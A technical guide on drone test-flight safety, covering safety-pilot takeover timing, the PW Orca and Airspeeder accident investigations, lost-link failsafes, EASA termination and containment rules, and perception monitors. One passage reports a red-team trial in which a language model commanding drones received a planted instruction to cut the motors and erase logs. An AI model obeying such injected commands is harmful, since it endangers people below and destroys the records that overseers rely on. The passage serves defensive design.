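NASA does not use a safety pilot when the drone flies beyond visual range. The ground station operator becomes the pilot in command and relies on displays, radar and other surveillance. NASA began training operators for this role in 2023. The five trainees completed three simulator sessions of up to four hours and practised nine emergencies before their live flights. In one exercise, satellite navigation failed and the drone began a slow automatic descent. The trainee had to track it by other means and decide whether to let it land or cut its motors before the wind carried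 it across the boundary.

The instructors noticed that overconfident trainees skipped steps, while those with little confidence responded late. After a break of two or three weeks, trainees had often forgotten parts of the earlier sessions. Real takeovers may be even further apart in a test programme that is going well, so the crew should practise them at the start of each test day.

### Where the seconds go

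NASA (2020) divides the remote pilot's task of avoiding other aircraft into detecting a conflict, determining a response and executing it. A takeover near people is easier to analyse in six stages. Suppose a drone is 10 metres above a lawn, descending at 2 m/s towards a standing person whom its detector has missed. The times in the table are assumptions for an attentive safety pilot holding the controller.

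| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The pilot sees the person under the drone | 1.5 s |
| Understanding | The pilot realises that the drone is not going to stop | 1.0 s |
| Deciding | The pilot chooses to hold | 0.5 s |
| Acting | The pilot finds the switch and moves it | 0.3 s |
| Link delay | The command reaches the autopilot | 0.2 s |
| Aircraft response | The drone slows to a stop at 5 m/s² | 0.4 s |

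The drone descends 7 metres before it begins to slow and another 0.4 metres while slowing. It stops 2.6 metres above the ground, about 0.8 metres above the head of someone 1.8 metres tall. If the pilot noticed the person one second later, the drone would hit them.

Understanding can take a long time because a drone that is about to stop correctly looks the same as one that has failed to detect the person, and the pilot naturally wants to wait and see whether it stops. The team can remove most of this delay by agreeing on a limit beforehand. For example, the pilot might command a hold whenever the drone is below 8 metres with someone under it. The pilot then no longer has to judge what the software will do next. If this eliminates the time for understanding and deciding, the drone begins to slow after 2 seconds instead of 3.5.

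A drone whose motors have stopped would fall 60 metres in the same 3.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. A takeover cannot stop such a fall. The crew can only use a parachute or other equipment that does not depend on the motors, and must deploy it early enough for it to work.

Horizontal flight can leave even less time. A drone flying at 10 m/s reaches a person 20 metres away in 2 seconds. It has to start braking before then to stop in time, as the next table shows for a braking rate of 5 m/s².

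| Speed | Time to reach the person | Stopping distance | Latest time to begin braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2 s | 10 m | 1.0 s |
| 5 m/s | 4 s | 2.5 m | 3.5 s |
| 2 m/s | 10 s | 0.4 m | 9.8 s |

At 10 m/s, a pilot who reacts in one second, EASA's default assumption, would stop the drone exactly at the person. Halving the speed more than triples the time available, because the drone covers the distance more slowly and needs less room to stop. If a takeover takes 3.5 seconds to reach the autopilot, the drone can fly at no more than about 3.9 m/s to stop 5 metres short of the person.

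### What measurements of remote pilots show

In measurements, remote pilots often took much longer than one second to respond, but their tasks were harder than pressing "hold". Ljungren's operator, for example, took 24.7 seconds while already dealing with two other warnings.

In research on avoiding other aircraft, NASA gave pilots in a simulator different radar ranges, which changed how early they received warnings. When the pilots failed to keep the required separation, the warning had usually lasted less than 25 seconds. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers 250 metres in that time. A safety pilot who only has to stop a nearby drone should be much faster than these pilots, who had to work out a manoeuvre from a display.

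Pilots may react more slowly in real flights than in a simulator. In *UAS Integration in the NAS Flight Test 6* (Vincent, Rorie and colleagues, 2021), qualified remote pilots flew a real Tigershark XP drone in California in October and November 2019 while a crewed aircraft approached in six scripted encounters. The pilots also had to coordinate with an air traffic controller. All the pilots kept the required separation, but they reacted more slowly and made larger manoeuvres than pilots in the earlier simulations. A team that measures takeover times only in a simulator should therefore add a margin to them.

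Drivers of automated cars face a similar task, and *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reviews several studies of them. In one, drivers with 5 seconds to take over reacted faster than those with 7 seconds but drove worse afterwards, so a short reaction time is not enough to show that someone has taken over well. In another, drivers took longer to grasp the wheel when the car explained the problem while asking them to take over.

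According to the review, these results should also apply to drones, although drone pilots generally have more information to process before they take control. An alert for an immediate takeover should therefore be a single tone or word, such as "hold". Any explanation should come earlier, as a caution, or after the drone has stopped.

These figures can't replace a measurement with the team's own crew and aircraft. An engineer can make the drone depart from its plan without warning, high over empty ground, and record when the departure begins, when the pilot moves a control and when the drone starts to slow. Recording the start of the departure matters because timing from the alarm would miss the delay before anyone knew there was a problem.

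The team should plan for its slowest takeovers, since an average doesn't show the ones slow enough to injure someone. Even if 30 surprise trials all take less than 3 seconds, the 3/n estimate means that up to one in ten takeovers could take longer. Pilots who know that a surprise is coming that day will also be more alert than usual, so the trials may underestimate normal takeover times.

### The PW Orca accident

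On 25 March 2025, a safety pilot's controller, which was meant to let the pilot intervene, shut down a drone in flight. The drone, a Phoenix Wings Orca, has wings and eight motors, takes off vertically, and weighed 38.9 kilograms that day. The AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025) describes a series of flights between a farm and a field beside Coventry Hospital in England, about 2.8 kilometres apart. The crew was preparing to demonstrate flights beyond visual range. This was an ordinary commercial operation, not a test of learned perception.

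The remote pilot sat at a ground station several miles away. The safety pilot stood at the hospital with a handheld controller that could steer the drone, end its flight in an emergency, and arm or disarm it. Arming powers the motors, and disarming cuts that power so people can approach the drone safely after landing. A third crew member at the farm could command take-off and landing, and an observer stood about halfway along the route.

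The ground station stayed connected to the drone throughout, but the safety pilot's controller had a shorter range and lost contact on the way to the farm. The two pilots kept their switches in the same position by talking over the radio. Both selected "disarm" after each landing and "arm" before each take-off, even when the safety pilot's controller was out of range. Their checklist did not require either pilot to confirm the other's setting.

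The first five flights went well. When the drone took off from the farm for the sixth, at 14:36:07, the safety pilot's switch was at "disarm". The safety pilot reported not moving the switch during the flight. The AAIB considers it most likely that the safety pilot had correctly selected "disarm" after the previous landing and that it stayed there. Fifty-two seconds after take-off, about 1.3 kilometres from the hospital, the drone came within range of the controller, received the "disarm" signal and almost immediately cut power to its motors.

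The manufacturer had foreseen this situation and designed the drone to ignore a "disarm" signal from a controller that had just come into range until someone moved the controller's switch to "arm" and back again. But in November 2024 the manufacturer had added a 200-millisecond filter to remove occasional glitches in the controller's signal. It did not test the new software with a controller set to "disarm" coming into range during flight. When it ran that test after the accident, the filter stopped the protection from working and the drone disarmed at once.

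Disarming also disabled the parachute, which would normally have released automatically once the drone was descending faster than 2,000 feet per minute, or about 10 m/s. The drone briefly held its height as it lost speed, then stalled and fell from 60 metres, reaching about 15 m/s. It hit the ground in a wood open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre. Nobody was hurt, but the AAIB concluded that the drone would probably have caused serious or fatal injuries if it had struck someone.

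The crew could not intervene effectively because disarming cut off remote control as well as power, and the emergency button could not release a disabled parachute. The operator had not realised that disarming would have this effect. The technical manual mentioned it, but less prominently than the warnings about the switch, and the operator said the manufacturer's training had not covered it.

A working parachute would have had little height to spare. The drone manufacturer's minimum for full effectiveness was 60 metres, the same as the drone's cruising height. A drone in free fall takes about one second to reach the descent rate that triggers the parachute, and falls 5 metres in that time. The parachute's maker gave a lower minimum of 40 metres, so the parachute might still have opened in time to soften the impact.

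### Is a second controller worth having?

The operator used the second controller as a safeguard. For this type of drone, the operator's operations manual included a safety pilot who could take manual control or end the flight near the landing site. The manufacturer considered a safety pilot unnecessary. It thought a second controller made the system more complex and allowed the two pilots' settings to stop matching. Customers flew the Orca in eight countries, and only this operator used a safety pilot.

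The accident supports the manufacturer's concern about confusion, because the drone would not have received a "disarm" signal without a second controller. But the misplaced switch would have been harmless if the manufacturer's own protection had worked. After the accident, the operator began reviewing the advantages and disadvantages of using a safety pilot.

An earlier British test shows why an operator might want a second controller. On 2 April 2024, a crew at White Waltham Airfield tested new software that let a Malloy T005 drone follow things visually. *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 13* (2025), published by the confidential incident-reporting programme CHIRP, reprints the AAIB's account. The drone had no satellite signal, so the crew could not apply a geofence. The remote pilot at first refused to fly, but went ahead partly because the crew had several ways to end the flight.

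When the pilot switched to automatic mode, the drone climbed and veered left. The pilot shouted "kill, kill, kill" and tried to end the flight from the main controller, but the developers had designed the software to ignore that command in automatic mode. The same command from the backup controller worked. The drone struck two unoccupied parked aircraft. Badly tuned flight control had caused the climb, and the account does not mention any perception error.

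CHIRP's advisory board thought that the pilot should first have switched the automatic mode off again. That might have restored control and would probably have made the main controller's termination command work too. The board suspected that the crew had come to think of termination as the first response to any problem because they had planned to rely on it. A pre-flight briefing should therefore specify the first takeover action for each stage of the test and when to give up on it and end the flight.

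The backup controller at White Waltham gave the crew a second way to send a command they needed, but the second controller in Coventry could also disarm the drone in flight, which nobody wanted. A safety pilot's controller should therefore offer hold, manual steering and emergency termination, but no way to disarm a flying drone. PX4 already ignores the arm/disarm switch during flight in Position mode and in automatic modes, but not in some manual modes. After the accident, the Orca's operator asked the manufacturer to remove in-flight disarming, and the manufacturer said it was considering the change.

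With several controllers, the team also has to decide which one controls the aircraft. PX4's *Manual Control* describes a setting that selects the active controller. CHIRP's *DUAS XX30*, which comments on the Orca accident, recommends that pilots check their switches just before taking control, confirm each handover aloud and practise handovers regularly. The operator has since added a check that the settings on the ground station and the second controller match.

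Other safety equipment can interfere with a takeover. On 17 March 2025, a Velos V3 drone in Wales made its first flight with a powerful new transponder, a device that broadcasts the aircraft's position to others. Shortly after the pilot changed the flight mode, the drone changed modes twice without a command and fell to the ground. CHIRP's *Drone FEEDBACK Edition 16* (2026) reprints the findings of the AAIB, which considers radio interference from the transponder the likely cause. Pressing a switch on the ground might not have revealed the problem, because the crew's preflight checks had appeared to resolve earlier connection faults.

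A team should therefore test the whole takeover path in the air, over empty ground and with all the equipment running, and repeat the test after any change to the software or radios. The test should deliberately include wrong settings. The Orca had completed 119 flights before the accident. On the earlier flights that day, the fault in the new software had no effect because the safety pilot's switch was at "arm" whenever the drone came back into range.

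## Lost links and ending the flight

A remote pilot can take over only while the command link works. If the link fails, the autopilot follows a preprogrammed response, which may not suit the situation. If the autopilot has failed too, the crew needs separate equipment to end the flight.

### What the aircraft does when the link fails

Radio links often drop out for a moment, so the autopilot waits before it reacts. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes two waits after the signal from the pilot's handheld controller stops. The drone first keeps following the last stick command until a timeout expires, then hovers for a set period in case the controller reconnects. If it does not, the drone carries out the chosen action, such as returning, landing or stopping its motors.

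The first wait is more dangerous near people than the second. If the pilot was descending at 2 m/s when the link failed, the drone descends another metre during a half-second timeout and 10 metres during a five-second one. COEX's *Failsafe configuration*, a guide from a maker of drone kits, recommends half a second. The crew can make the second wait longer to avoid an unnecessary return, because the drone hovers during it.

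Many drones also have a link to the ground station, with its own lost-link setting. If both this link and the controller link fail, PX4 carries out the more severe of the two actions. For example, if the crew chose "return" for the controller and "land" for the ground station, the drone will land. A hill or a source of interference can easily cut both links at once, so the crew should plan for losing both.

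PX4 also lets users choose flight modes in which the drone ignores the loss of the controller, including offboard mode, in which an onboard computer steers. If offboard mode is selected for this exception, a drone in a closed-loop test would keep following its perception and planning software even though the safety pilot could no longer intervene. Ignoring the loss makes more sense for a waypoint mission over empty ground, where finishing the route may be safer than leaving it.

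### Why each response can be wrong near people

| Response | Suitable if | Dangerous if |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the route | The rest of the route is clear | Someone has walked under it |
| Hold | The link is likely to recover soon | The drone is above someone and its battery is running out |
| Return | The way back is clear | The path crosses a person or an obstacle |
| Land | The ground directly below is clear | Someone is underneath |
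| Stop the motors | The whole area where the drone could fall is empty | Anyone is in that area |

A drone returning home in a straight line can fly over people its planned route avoided. Suppose the crew launches from the south end of a field, a participant lies 60 metres to the north, and the drone is filming from 40 metres beyond them. The programmed route went around the participant, but the straight line home passes over them. A geofence around the field will not prevent this because the whole line is inside it. If the participant instead lies at the far end of the field and the route never goes beyond them, no return line can cross them.

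Returning also requires working navigation. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) compares that aircraft's escape with several others. In one, a compass error put a DJI Matrice 600 into manual mode, in which it did not respond to the return command. By the time the pilot realised this, the drone was out of sight, and the wind carried it onto the roof of a house.

An uncontrolled aircraft can fly for days before it runs out of energy. The AAIB mentions a 25-kilogram fixed-wing drone that escaped during a test flight in Latvia in May 2020 with enough fuel for 90 hours, or 6,300 kilometres at its speed of about 70 km/h. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport, and searchers found the drone in a tree 13 days after take-off.

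### How termination differs from a takeover

Flight termination deliberately ends the flight of an aircraft that is out of control, so that it comes down before reaching people farther away. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) classes it as an emergency measure, for use when contingency measures have failed. Termination usually gives up control by stopping the motors. A takeover is instead meant to restore control, and an emergency landing, including one guided by a camera, needs working motors to bring the aircraft down under control.

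SORA counts an unplanned termination as a loss of control, even inside the operational volume. It gives each operation a level from I to VI, called its SAIL, and higher levels allow fewer losses of control. At level II, EASA assumes fewer than one loss of control in 100 flight hours, so a single unplanned termination in a 100-hour programme reaches that rate.

### The parts of a termination system

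A radio-operated termination system has a ground unit with a button, a receiver on the aircraft, and a switch that cuts power to the motors. EASA's 2022 document describes a simple design that operators can declare compliant for operations up to SAIL II. It recommends the method for aircraft no more than 3 metres across. The central requirement is to keep the termination system separate from the equipment that controls the aircraft.

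The termination system must use a different receiver, ground unit and frequency band from the command link. If both links use mobile networks, EASA recommends a different provider for each. The pilot must be able to tell when the termination system is unavailable.

The flight termination system may share the aircraft's power supply, because losing that supply would stop the motors anyway. However, a fault such as the wrong voltage must not both disable the termination system and let the aircraft fly away.

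An automatic trigger that depends on position needs a separate source of position data. EASA accepts a second source of the same type, such as another satellite receiver. A second receiver protects against a broken one, but interference that shifts both position estimates by 40 metres could delay both the trigger and the geofence.

In EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document*, the drone company Azur Drones gives two examples of other triggers. One is a combination of stick movements that brakes the rotors. It relies on the ordinary command link, so it would not work after that link failed. The other is a sensor that cuts power when the aircraft tilts too far for too long. It needs no radio, but it would not react to an aircraft that flies away level.

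PX4 can also end a flight and release a parachute. This is a useful extra safeguard, but a frozen autopilot may not be able to stop its own motors. A team that relies on this function alone has no separate termination system.

EASA's method does not require a parachute. A parachute softens the impact but needs height to open, and the motors must stop first so that the propellers do not catch its lines. If it takes 2 seconds from motor cut-off to full opening, the drone can fall almost 20 metres in that time. It would give little protection in the last 20 metres of a landing test, where failing to detect a person matters most. The manufacturer's minimum height applies only if the parachute is armed, and the PW Orca's parachute was not armed after the aircraft disarmed in flight.

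### How much testing supports the system

EASA requires at least ten activations of the termination system on the bench, ten on the ground with the system installed in the aircraft, and twenty in flight. In the flight tests, the team can record the termination signal without stopping the motors. After any failure, the team has to find the cause and repeat the tests, starting with those on the bench.

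By the 3/n estimate, 40 activations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 7.5 per cent. EASA also requires as many further activations as the system is likely to need in its lifetime, including routine checks. If that number is 260, the total is 300, which without a failure would support a rate of about 1 per cent under the test conditions.

EASA's calculation for a SAIL II operation starts with fewer than one loss of control in 100 flight hours. It assumes that no more than a tenth of these take the aircraft out of the operational volume, which is a rate of one in 1,000 hours. If the termination system then fails once in 100 times, the rate of leaving the ground risk buffer is:

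0.001 per hour × 0.01 = 0.00001 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours

EASA gives the termination system's failure rate per flight hour, but the calculation should use the chance that the system fails when someone uses it. Multiplying that chance by the chance that the aircraft leaves the volume is also valid only if the two failures have different causes. If one fault can cause both, the result makes the operation look much safer than it is.

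### What containment requires

A test over a closed field can have a low SAIL because few people there are at risk, so SORA accepts a less reliable aircraft. But if a town borders the field, that aircraft poses a much greater risk there. In such cases, EASA requires that no single failure of the aircraft, or of an external system it relies on, can take it beyond the ground risk buffer.

SORA has three levels of containment, and the table shows what EASA requires for each.

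| Level | Leaving the operational volume | Leaving the ground risk buffer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No probable single failure may cause it, or less than once in 1,000 flight hours | No separate requirement | A declaration, backed by a review of the design and tests of the termination procedure |
| Medium | Same as low | No single failure may cause it | Supporting evidence, including flight tests or a validated simulation |
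| High | No remote single failure may cause it, or less than once in 10,000 flight hours | Same as medium | EASA's verification of the design |

A "probable" failure is one that designers expect at least once in the life of an aircraft. A "remote" failure is unlikely in any one aircraft but likely to occur several times across all aircraft of that type. At every level, the crew or the equipment must end the flight immediately if the aircraft leaves the operational volume.

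The required containment level depends on the aircraft's size, the SAIL and the number of people nearby. For a drone up to 3 metres across at SAIL II, low containment is enough if the adjacent ground area averages fewer than 500 people per square kilometre. Medium containment is enough for averages up to 5,000, and high containment for averages up to 50,000. These limits assume that buildings give people no protection. Crowds of 40,000 or more within a kilometre of the operational volume also raise the requirement.

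If the only town in an adjacent area of 80 square kilometres has 27,000 people, the average density is about 340 people per square kilometre. At that density, low containment would be enough for the 3-metre drone, even if the nearest houses stood just outside the buffer. A careful team would use the medium requirements there anyway, because the average doesn't show how close the town is to the test site.

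EASA defines a failure as something that stops a component from working as intended, and treats design errors separately. A detector that misses a person because its training data were poor has not failed in this sense. At medium and high containment, any software whose errors could directly take the aircraft beyond the buffer must meet a recognised development standard. A team with a separate termination system can fly experimental perception software without showing that it meets such a standard, because an error in that software cannot stop the termination system from ending the flight.

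Britain uses the same numerical limits, but under its *Containment requirements* the CAA assesses evidence even for low containment. For medium containment, the CAA accepts a separate termination system, a second flight control system that ends the flight in a controlled way, a tether, or a health monitor that acts when a critical function such as navigation fails. A tether suits early closed-loop tests because it needs no radio or software. EASA requires the tether to be short enough, strong enough and out of reach of the propellers.

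Companies disputed how prescriptive EASA's method should be. Several asked whether an "independent" system had to be an add-on or could be built into an aircraft in which no single failure led to escape. EASA removed the word "independent" but kept the separation requirements. It said the built-in approach could also satisfy the rule, but not through the simple declaration.

Some of them also wanted EASA to replace "flight termination system" with the broader term "means to terminate the flight". The broader term appears in EU rules and in prEN 4709-006, a draft European standard that the standards body ASD-STAN was writing for drones in the EU's C5 and C6 classes. EASA kept its own term because it wanted to prescribe one simple solution. EASA's pre-defined risk assessments for two common kinds of operation use the broader term. They require a means that works independently of the automatic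 flight controls, forces the aircraft down and prevents it from flying on under power.

### The Alauda Airspeeder accident

On 4 July 2019, the Australian company Alauda Racing demonstrated the Airspeeder Mk II, a remotely piloted racing aircraft, at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The aircraft had four motors, weighed 95 kilograms and was 3 metres long. It was a three-quarter-size version of an aircraft meant to carry a person, and it had no learned perception. About 200 guests watched, most of them from a roof terrace.

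The aircraft had no satellite navigation, geofence or return function. It was designed to level itself and keep the last throttle setting if it lost its control link. The crew's only backup was a kill switch.

About 65 seconds after take-off, the aircraft was in a climbing turn when it levelled without a command. The pilot immediately alerted the colleague in charge of the kill switch, who tried it without effect. All of the aircraft's thrust now pointed upwards, and it rose at about 2,000 feet per minute while the pilot told the guests to take cover.

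The aircraft climbed for just over four minutes to about 8,000 feet, entering airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a wheat field about 40 metres from occupied houses on the edge of Chichester, hitting the ground at about 23 m/s. Nobody was hurt, which the AAIB attributed to providence.

The AAIB could not determine why the link failed, but it considered interference or a fault in the onboard control system the likely causes. The transmitter had a hundredth of the power the company had used in Australia, and British rules did not permit airborne use of its frequency. The day before, another Airspeeder had landed hard after losing power. The company had moved the control box from that aircraft to the one that lost its link without inspecting the circuits.

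### Why the kill switch did not help

The switch had several features that EASA would later require, including its own frequency, receiver and ground unit. It also had its own battery. To use it, someone had to type a command on a laptop that had an unprotected transmitter hanging from a USB cable.

The onboard kill switch controlled a relay, an electrically operated contact that supplied power to the flight controller. The company had wired the relay to stay closed if the switch lost power, so that a faulty switch would not bring the aircraft down. The aircraft could then keep flying normally after its last safeguard had failed. The switch sent no signal to the crew, so they could find out that it had failed only by trying to use it.

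The crew had tested the kill switch successfully before take-off. But they had checked radio reception around the site only for the main control link, with the control box outside the aircraft's aluminium frame. Investigators later found that a relay and a power lead had detached from the kill switch's circuit board. When they reattached the parts, the switch worked every time. They could not tell whether the parts had come loose before the crash or because of it.

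The AAIB suggested wiring the relay the other way, so that a failed kill switch would cut power to the flight controller and stop the motors. It also concluded that stopping the motors automatically as soon as the link failed would have been safer, because the aircraft would have fallen in an area meant to be empty. However, two fuel tankers were parked in that area's safety buffer, and the pilot flew parts of the display there.

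A working switch might also have been too slow. At the permitted maximum of 11 m/s and 20 metres above the ground, the crew had 2.1 seconds to keep the falling aircraft inside the buffer and 4.8 seconds to keep it short of the viewing platform. But the aircraft reached 25 m/s. At that speed, it would have travelled 50 metres during the fall alone, more than the buffer's 45-metre width, and the crew would have had about one second to protect the guests.

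### How the regulator approved the flight

The CAA knew that the aircraft relied on the kill switch, so it limited the aircraft's speed and height. Its calculations included the fall but not the time someone would need to notice a problem and act. In its safety assessment, the company called a radio failure improbable and listed the kill switch as protection against it, but did not consider what would happen if both failed.

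The CAA did not inspect the aircraft, meet the company or see a wiring diagram before issuing the exemption on 3 July. The company stated in its documents that the aircraft had passed an airworthiness assessment by Australia's regulator. The CAA contacted that regulator, which asked it to get the company's permission first. The CAA then issued the exemption using only the company's information. The Australian regulator later told the AAIB that it had not specifically assessed the aircraft.

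Two CAA staff came to watch the flight and asked to attend the briefing beforehand, but the crew had already begun its checks and declined. An inspection would have revealed that the equipment listed in the company's documents for monitoring height and battery voltage was missing. Weeks later, the company reported that the crew had chosen not to use the kill switch because the aircraft was over the crowd. Its chief pilot then told investigators that the crew had tried to use it.

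The AAIB made 15 safety recommendations, including that the CAA inspect unfamiliar aircraft and watch a test flight before authorising them, set minimum standards for safety systems, and review radio surveys where a safety system depends on radio. By the time the report came out in February 2021, the CAA had hired an inspector with a background in airworthiness and avionics and added peer review to its audits. The company had stopped flying the Mk II and introduced a safety management system.

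The Airspeeder would probably not meet even today's low containment level. An aircraft will probably lose a radio link at least once in its life, and that alone could let the Airspeeder escape unless someone stopped it within seconds.

### Who or what should trigger termination

A person can check whether anyone is underneath before stopping the motors, but needs time and a working radio. An automatic trigger avoids both problems, but a false alarm can cause it to drop a functioning aircraft on someone. EASA's method allows either and assumes a total delay of 3 seconds, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 30 metres.

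For most tests, it is best to have both an automatic trigger and a manual command for ending the flight. The trigger should act at the edge of the operational volume, where the ground risk buffer leaves room for the aircraft to fall. Inside the volume, the safety pilot's command should work in any mode, unlike at White Waltham, where the software ignored the main controller's command. If the command link fails but navigation still works, the drone can hold or return. An aircraft like the Airspeeder can do neither, so its motors should stop as soon as the link is lost if the ground below is empty.

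Neither the perception system nor other experimental software should have any part in triggering or blocking termination. If the motor cut-off were delayed while the detector reported people below, a false detection could keep a runaway aircraft flying. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a language model commanded real drones, and one trial included a planted instruction to cut the motors and erase the logs. The model refused and the drone never armed. A single refusal is weak evidence, and a team need not rely on it if such software has no access to the motor cut-off. The drones in that project also had a separate radio kill switch, which the team tested on both of its GPS-guided aircraft.

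### When stopping the motors is worse than flying on

Termination is usually the wrong response to a perception error. Suppose a 5-kilogram drone is descending at 2 m/s, 10 metres above the head of someone its detector has missed. At that speed, it would hit them with 10 joules of energy, though its spinning propellers could still cause serious cuts. If the pilot stopped the motors, it would hit them at about 14 m/s with 500 joules. According to the AAIB, a blunt object of that weight could kill someone after falling 3 metres, hitting with about 140 joules. The pilot should command a hold instead.

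If the drone does not respond to the hold, the pilot may have to choose between dropping it immediately and letting it fly on. Waiting a second or two can be safer if a participant is below and the ground a few metres ahead is empty, but it can be much worse if a participant is ahead or a town lies beyond the boundary. A pilot cannot work this out in two seconds, so the team should mark on a map beforehand where stopping the motors could injure someone, allowing for the distance the drone travels while falling.

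## Checking the perception system during flight

The crew can take over or end the flight only after a person or an automated system detects a problem, and the perception system's missed detections are easy to overlook. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors to catch such errors automatically, but perception is much harder to monitor than position or speed.

### Runtime assurance step by step

Runtime assurance lets an aircraft use software that engineers cannot fully verify, by limiting the harm when that software goes wrong. Slagel and colleagues describe its basic form, the simplex architecture. An untrusted function, such as a learned planner, steers the aircraft. A monitor repeatedly checks a condition that is simple enough for engineers to verify. If the condition no longer holds, a switch transfers control to a trusted fallback that is less capable but reliable.

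Suppose a learned planner can fly a drone at up to 10 m/s inside a boundary, and the fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², which stops the drone within 10 metres. If the monitor checks the distance to the boundary ten times a second, the drone can cover another metre before the next check, so the monitor has to trigger braking while at least 11 metres remain. With one check a second, it has to trigger braking while at least 20 metres remain. Position errors would add to both distances.

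NASA's team also used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish when such a system is safe. In simplified form, they wrote the system as a loop:

((?M ; α) ∪ (?¬M ; β))*

Here M is the monitor's condition, α is the untrusted software and β is the fallback. If M holds, α flies the aircraft for a limited time until the next check. If M fails, β flies it instead, and the star means that the loop repeats. For the drone at the boundary, the proof requires three things:

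1. At the start, the drone is inside the boundary with enough room to carry on or to stop.
2. Whatever the planner does between two checks, the drone stays inside the boundary and still has room to stop.
3. If the fallback starts with that much room, it keeps the drone inside the boundary for as long as it runs.

All of this holds even if the planner makes poor decisions, as long as engineers know how far it can move the aircraft between checks.

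The fallback can be harder to get right than the monitor. Hovering keeps the drone inside the boundary only until the battery runs out, so it does not meet the last requirement by itself. The team has to add another step, such as landing on a prepared pad, and make sure it starts while the battery has enough charge to finish it.

### Why perception is harder to check

To enforce the rule "do not descend onto a person" instead of "stay inside the boundary", the monitor has to locate people, which is the perception system's task. If a simpler component could do that reliably, the team would not need the learned detector.

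Ferreira and colleagues explain the difference with two ground vehicles. A factory robot must not hit people, so its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by laser. This works because the laser measures distance directly and stopping for every obstacle is acceptable. A car has to stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow down for another vehicle, and a simple laser reading does not distinguish them. A camera image contains the necessary information, but extracting it requires a learned model.

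A drone landing in a test field is more like the factory robot than the car. A check using an accurate enough lidar could reject any landing spot with an object more than 15 centimetres high, including a person lying down. It would also reject spots with tall grass or shrubs, as the UH-1 helicopter's software did, but a test team can avoid this by mowing the field beforehand.

A trusted fallback for perception is also hard to find. Slagel and colleagues suggest that a person could review doubtful detections in the near term, and a more capable classifier on the ground might do so later. Both options need a working radio link, and the aircraft keeps moving until the answer arrives. During a landing test, a safer fallback is an action that needs no perception, such as stopping the descent, then returning along a route the crew has already checked.

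### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues divide monitors for learned perception into three kinds, according to what they check.

An **operational design domain (ODD) monitor** checks whether the aircraft is flying in the conditions that engineers designed its perception system for. It can use simple rules and data from sensors other than the camera. For the drone hovering in low sun, the monitor could calculate the sun's height from the time and the drone's position, and reject the detector's output whenever the sun was less than 15 degrees above the horizon. Engineers can verify a rule like this as they would other software.

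An **out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor** checks whether the input resembles the training data. If mud splashes onto the lens at midday, the time, height and position are all within the operational design domain (ODD), but the image is blurred in a way that no training image was. The monitor checks only the input, so it may reject images the detector would have handled correctly.

An **out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor** checks for signs that this specific model is making an error. For example, a detector might miss someone in a green jacket sitting on grass, even though the light is good and the image resembles the training data. The network's internal values may still differ from those it usually produces when its output is correct. These signs depend on the network, so a team that retrains its detector has to test the monitor again.

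Researchers have often used "out-of-distribution" for both unfamiliar input and model error. Dario and colleagues separate the two because they do not always occur together, and a test team needs to know which one a monitor was built to detect.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues compared the three kinds by building one of each for a detector that finds the runway in images taken during a landing approach. The detector was a small version of YOLO, a widely used family of object-detection networks. They started with 12,212 synthetic training images made with Google Earth Studio and kept the 64 per cent that fell within the ODD they had defined. They tested the detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

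The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach, such as a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees and a roll of no more than 10 degrees. It did not check the weather, because the dataset had no weather information.

The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which reflects how varied the pixel values are. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.

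The OMS monitor used values from the network's last layer before the output. Dario and colleagues collected these values for correct detections in the training images, divided them into groups, and recorded each group's range. During the test, the monitor rejected any detection whose values lay outside all of these ranges.

The detector counted as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew the box around the runway inaccurately. A box counted as accurate if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 per cent of the total area the two boxes covered. This standard is strict enough that a box of the right size fails if it is off to one side by 18 per cent of its width.

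*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), introduced the three measures used in the experiment. When each image is either right or wrong, safety gain is the share of all images that were wrong and that the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that were wrong but accepted, and availability cost is the share that were right but rejected. The last column of the table follows from these three figures.

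| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the detector's errors. Their separate gains add up to 12.7 per cent and their combined gain was 9.7 per cent, so they mostly caught different errors. This supports Dario and colleagues' main argument that the three kinds of monitor complement each other.

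The last column is less encouraging. The three monitors rejected about 41 per cent of all images and removed 9.7 percentage points of error, but rejecting that many at random would have removed 8.2. An aircraft that keeps taking images until the monitors accept one would still act on a wrong output nearly 18 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without the monitors. The OMS monitor was the best at picking out errors, since the detector was wrong on 38 per cent of the images that OMS rejected. For each of the other two monitors, the figure was about 22 per cent, barely higher than the detector's overall error rate.

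The monitors also interrupt the approach. If the aircraft broke off at the first rejected image, and each image had an independent 59 per cent chance of acceptance, only about one approach in 200 would get through ten images. Consecutive images are similar, so more would get through in practice, but a team would still need a rule for how many rejections trigger the fallback.

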